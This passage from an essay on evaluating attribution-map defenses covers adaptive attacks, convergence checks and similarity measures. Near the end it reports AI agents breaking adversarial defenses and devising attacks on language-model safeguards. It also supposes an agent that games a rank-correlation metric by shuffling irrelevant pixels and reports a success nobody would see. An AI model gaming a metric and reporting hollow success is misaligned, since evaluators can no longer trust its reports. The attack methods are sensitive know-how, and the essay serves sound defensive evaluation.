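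The hospital can keep the shifts themselves secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random shifts meet both conditions. But if the hospital used one secret shift for every image, an attacker with a copy of the network could find it by computing the map for each possible shift and seeing which one matches the hospital's.

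In their view, an attack that exceeds the stated limits is useful research but doesn't break the defense. But a defense advertised as general should also be tested against rotations, shifts and ordinary image damage. If the hospital says only that its maps "resist manipulation", it has to run those tests too.

The attacker's loss has to target the defended map, which is the one the hospital displays. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) compares explainers on networks trained so that their gradients highlight the top left corner of every image. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps became unreadable, while maps from the paper's own attribution method changed little. But the training targeted only the gradients, so this was a static test of the new method.

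Against the hospital, the attacker could minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(x')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|h_{s_i}(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2$$

where $h_{s_i}$ is the map computed with shift $s_i$ and then moved back. If the first term reaches zero, every shifted map equals the target, and so does their median. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack, and many of the evaluations they re-tested used losses that were not.

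This loss is stricter than the attacker needs, because the median reaches the target once more than half of the maps do. She should therefore also try a loss that contains the median itself. The median of 20 scores depends only on the middle two, so most of the maps would give her no gradient. To avoid this, she can use the real median on the forward pass and an average on the backward pass. During the search, she also has to replace ReLU with softplus and ignore the rounding, but the final check uses the real network and the complete defense.

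The evaluator should first turn off the randomness by setting every shift to zero. This reduces the defense to plain saliency with rounded scores, so an attack that still fails probably contains a bug. The evaluator can then turn the shifts back on. There are nine possible positions along each axis and therefore only 81 possible shifts, so an attacker with enough computing power can average over all of them.

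Other defenses have far more possible random choices, so the attacker has to sample them. Sampling too few can make a weak defense look strong, as happened with ME-Net. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, reports that tests of defenses that clean images with diffusion models had the same fault and also used approximate gradients. Those defenses remained vulnerable to a proper attack even with a majority vote over several runs.

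**Convergence.** If doubling the number of steps brings the maps closer to the target, the original attack stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting the attack's progress, trying different step sizes, and using at least ten random starting points. Attacks on classifiers usually converge within 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

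With ten shifts per step, 500 steps and ten starting points, the attacker has to differentiate 50,000 maps for each image. A hospital that doesn't have enough compute to do this for its whole test set should use fewer images rather than fewer steps. With 100 randomly chosen images, the standard error of a fooling rate is at most 5 percentage points. A weak attack always makes the defense look stronger than it is, by an unknown amount.

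The evaluator should try an attacker who wants a particular region highlighted, one who wants a region to show no attribution, and one who wants any map unlike the original. Each may need a different loss, so the evaluator should try several. A poor choice can hide most of a network's vulnerability. Hahnemann and colleagues raised the fooling rate on undefended networks from 22.6 to 99.3 percent by changing the loss.

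An evaluator who runs several attacks should combine their results image by image. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 50 out of 100, and another succeeds on images 41 to 80. Their separate success rates are 50 and 40 percent, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 80 percent.

Weaker attacks are useful as controls. Perturbations made for the plain map should do less damage than a direct attack, and so should a gradient-free search, which compares the maps of many altered images. If either does more damage, the direct attack should be improved. A gradient-free search can also succeed on a ReLU network without replacing the ReLUs with softplus, if its changes are large enough to cross the points where a ReLU's slope changes.

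Random noise is another control, but it can't replace an attack. Max-Sensitivity, a common robustness score, is the largest change in a map across a set of random perturbations. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses 50 perturbations. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails once in a billion random trials has only about a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a million, but an attacker may find the failure directly.

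**Unlimited changes.** An attack on a classifier must succeed if the attacker can change the image without limit, because she can replace it with a picture from another class. This check needs adjusting for attribution maps, because the attacker has to preserve the predicted class and some target maps may be impossible for any image. The evaluator can use the map of another image with the same predicted class as the target, and penalize only a change of class. The attacker could then reach the target by submitting that other image, so if her search still ends far from the target, the search method is inadequate.

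A further check is to let the attacker change each pixel by up to half the intensity range, without having to preserve the prediction. The attacker can then turn any image solid gray. If the defense still keeps every attacked map close to the original, all the original maps must be close to the gray image's map, and therefore to each other, so the defense is stable only because its maps hardly vary from image to image.

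The evaluator should also test the defense on clean inputs. The hospital's defense doesn't change the network, so the network's accuracy can't fall, but robust networks are often less accurate. *SAM* (2020) reports that robust versions of two ImageNet classifiers scored 51 and 56 percent on ordinary images, compared with 69 and 76 percent for the originals. For a defense that raises alarms, such as CAD-Detect, the evaluator should report the false alarms at every threshold, since a single threshold can be chosen to make the defense look good.

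Taking the median could still make the maps worse by erasing small features, such as a cluster of abnormal cells. To check, the evaluator can compare the defended maps with the plain ones on clean images, much as the two-model measures do for retrained networks. *EvalAttAI* (2023) notes that a stable map need not show which pixels matter to the model, so she should also delete the highlighted pixels and see whether the network's score falls.

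### What is harder than for classifiers

A test image has a correct label, so an evaluator can check whether an attack on the prediction succeeded. *SAM* notes that attribution maps had no common set of correct answers, so researchers used substitutes, such as whether the relevance falls on the labeled object. An evaluator can show that an attacker changed a map, but showing that the new map is worse is harder.

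An attack on an attribution map also has many more possible targets than an attack on a label. An evaluator can try all 999 wrong labels for an ImageNet picture, but can't try every wrong map. A defense that stops an attacker from making the map highlight a square in the center may fail when the target is a small patch near the edge. An untargeted attack covers every wrong map in principle, but its result depends on how the evaluator measures the change in the map.

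Attacks on gradient maps are already slow because they require second derivatives, and attacks on the input take even more computation for perturbation explainers. A LIME map takes about 2,000 queries, so a 500-step attack would run the network about a million times per image, and averaging over LIME's random choices would add more runs.

### Similarity measures that disagree

The evaluator must also choose how to score the attack. The catalog of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists average distances and success rates as the two common choices. A few ruined maps can produce the same average as many slightly altered ones, while a success rate can change a lot with the threshold for success.

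Readers may need a measure's formula as well as its name. Wang and Kong define Kendall's rank correlation as the proportion of pixel pairs that have the same order in both maps. The usual definition subtracts from this the proportion of pairs whose order has flipped. If 70 percent of pairs keep their order and the rest flip, the first definition gives 0.7 and the second 0.4. The formula printed in their paper also counts only pairs in which the earlier pixel has the higher score, so two identical maps would typically get about 0.5 rather than 1. This may just be a misprint.

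Kiourti and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that ranking measures overstate fragility because they penalize changes unfairly. A simple example supports this. Suppose a map has 100 pixels, of which five have scores between 0.9 and 1 and the others have scores below 0.01. An attack leaves the five alone and shuffles the other scores. A reader would see the same map, and its cosine similarity to the original is above 0.99. But the expected rank correlation is 0.14, because the measure gives the order of the 95 irrelevant pixels as much weight as the order of the five that matter.

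The same measure can also miss a successful attack. Suppose an attacker moves a patch of 500 randomly ranked pixels to the top of a map with 50,000 pixels and leaves the order of the others unchanged. The brightest part of the map is false, yet the rank correlation is still about 0.98. Ranking measures therefore don't always exaggerate fragility, and the objection is not a good reason to dismiss a defense's bad scores on several kinds of measure.

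Wang and colleagues reported four measures and concluded that smoothed maps were more robust "on most metrics". Four measures are more informative than one, but a defender who picks them after seeing the results can usually find some that favor the defense. It is better to choose them in advance to match the threat model. If the hospital worries about a false bright spot, it should measure how much relevance the attacker can place there. The attack should optimize the same quantity, and the hospital should report how much that quantity changes under random noise of the same size as the attack. People can also judge a sample of the maps, as they did in the Grad-CAM re-test.

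### What reviewers asked for

One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of the 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues objected that it reported results for only one setting of each competing training method, although stronger settings would have traded accuracy for robustness. The reviewer wanted each method tested at many settings, with accuracy plotted against robustness, to see whether any method was more robust at the same accuracy. Another reviewer thought Smooth Surface Regularization was much weaker than IG-NORM without being much faster.

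A third reviewer asked for attacks prepared on one network and tested on another, and suggested considering attackers who manipulate the model. The fourth, who had complained that the paper did not measure how much its results varied, suggested repeatedly resampling the test images at random and recalculating the averages, which would not require repeating the experiments. This reviewer also suggested an arbitrary target such as a large plus sign, but only to make a figure easier to read.

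These requests are sensible, and Carlini and colleagues also recommend transferred attacks. But most of the requests would have made the comparison between defenses fairer or more precise without making the attack stronger. No reviewer asked whether 50 steps were enough, whether the attack averaged over enough noisy copies, or whether another loss would do more damage. The paper had already attacked the smoothed maps directly, which may have reassured the reviewers.

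### Attacks written by AI agents

Better attacks have been scarce partly because they take expert time. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defense. That is less clear now. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defenses against adversarial examples. The strongest combination of agents broke 37 percent of the defenses in their original research code and 87 percent of those rewritten as exercises. The best single model mentioned, Claude Opus 4, broke 30 percent of the defenses in their original code.

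An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* gives more detail on where the agents failed. An attack counted as successful if it cut a defense's accuracy to less than half its normal level. Of the 51 real defenses, the agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running, made 22 differentiable, completed a single attack step on 13 and completed a full attack on 11. Old software was a particular obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The agent never found the remedy when a defense had obfuscated gradients that pointed in useless directions.

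Those models are well over a year old, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attacks on language-model safeguards that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. They did so mostly by recombining and tuning known techniques, which is roughly how Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defenses they tested.

Agents could make testing much cheaper. Carlini and colleagues mention that the team that re-tested the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. In the earlier *AutoAdvExBench* experiments, model fees were $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. But the researchers could get the defenses to run from only 46 of the 211 papers with public code they started with, so defenders would still help by releasing working code and trained networks.

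Agents don't remove the cost of computation. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the 16,320 hours of computation for the Grad-CAM re-test would cost about $33,000. Much of that computation went into training networks, so testing a single defense that leaves the network unchanged should cost far less.

Checking an agent's work is also harder for attribution maps than for classifiers, where the evaluator can count the misclassified images. An agent told to lower the rank correlation between two maps could shuffle the irrelevant pixels, as in the 100-pixel example, and report success even though no doctor would notice the change. The evaluator would have to give the agent a measure that reflects what users see, and inspect some of the maps herself.

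No comparable benchmark for attribution defenses appears to exist. SHLIME, CAD-Detect and Channel-Wise Feature Normalization would be good places to start, because the obvious attacks on them need only known techniques.
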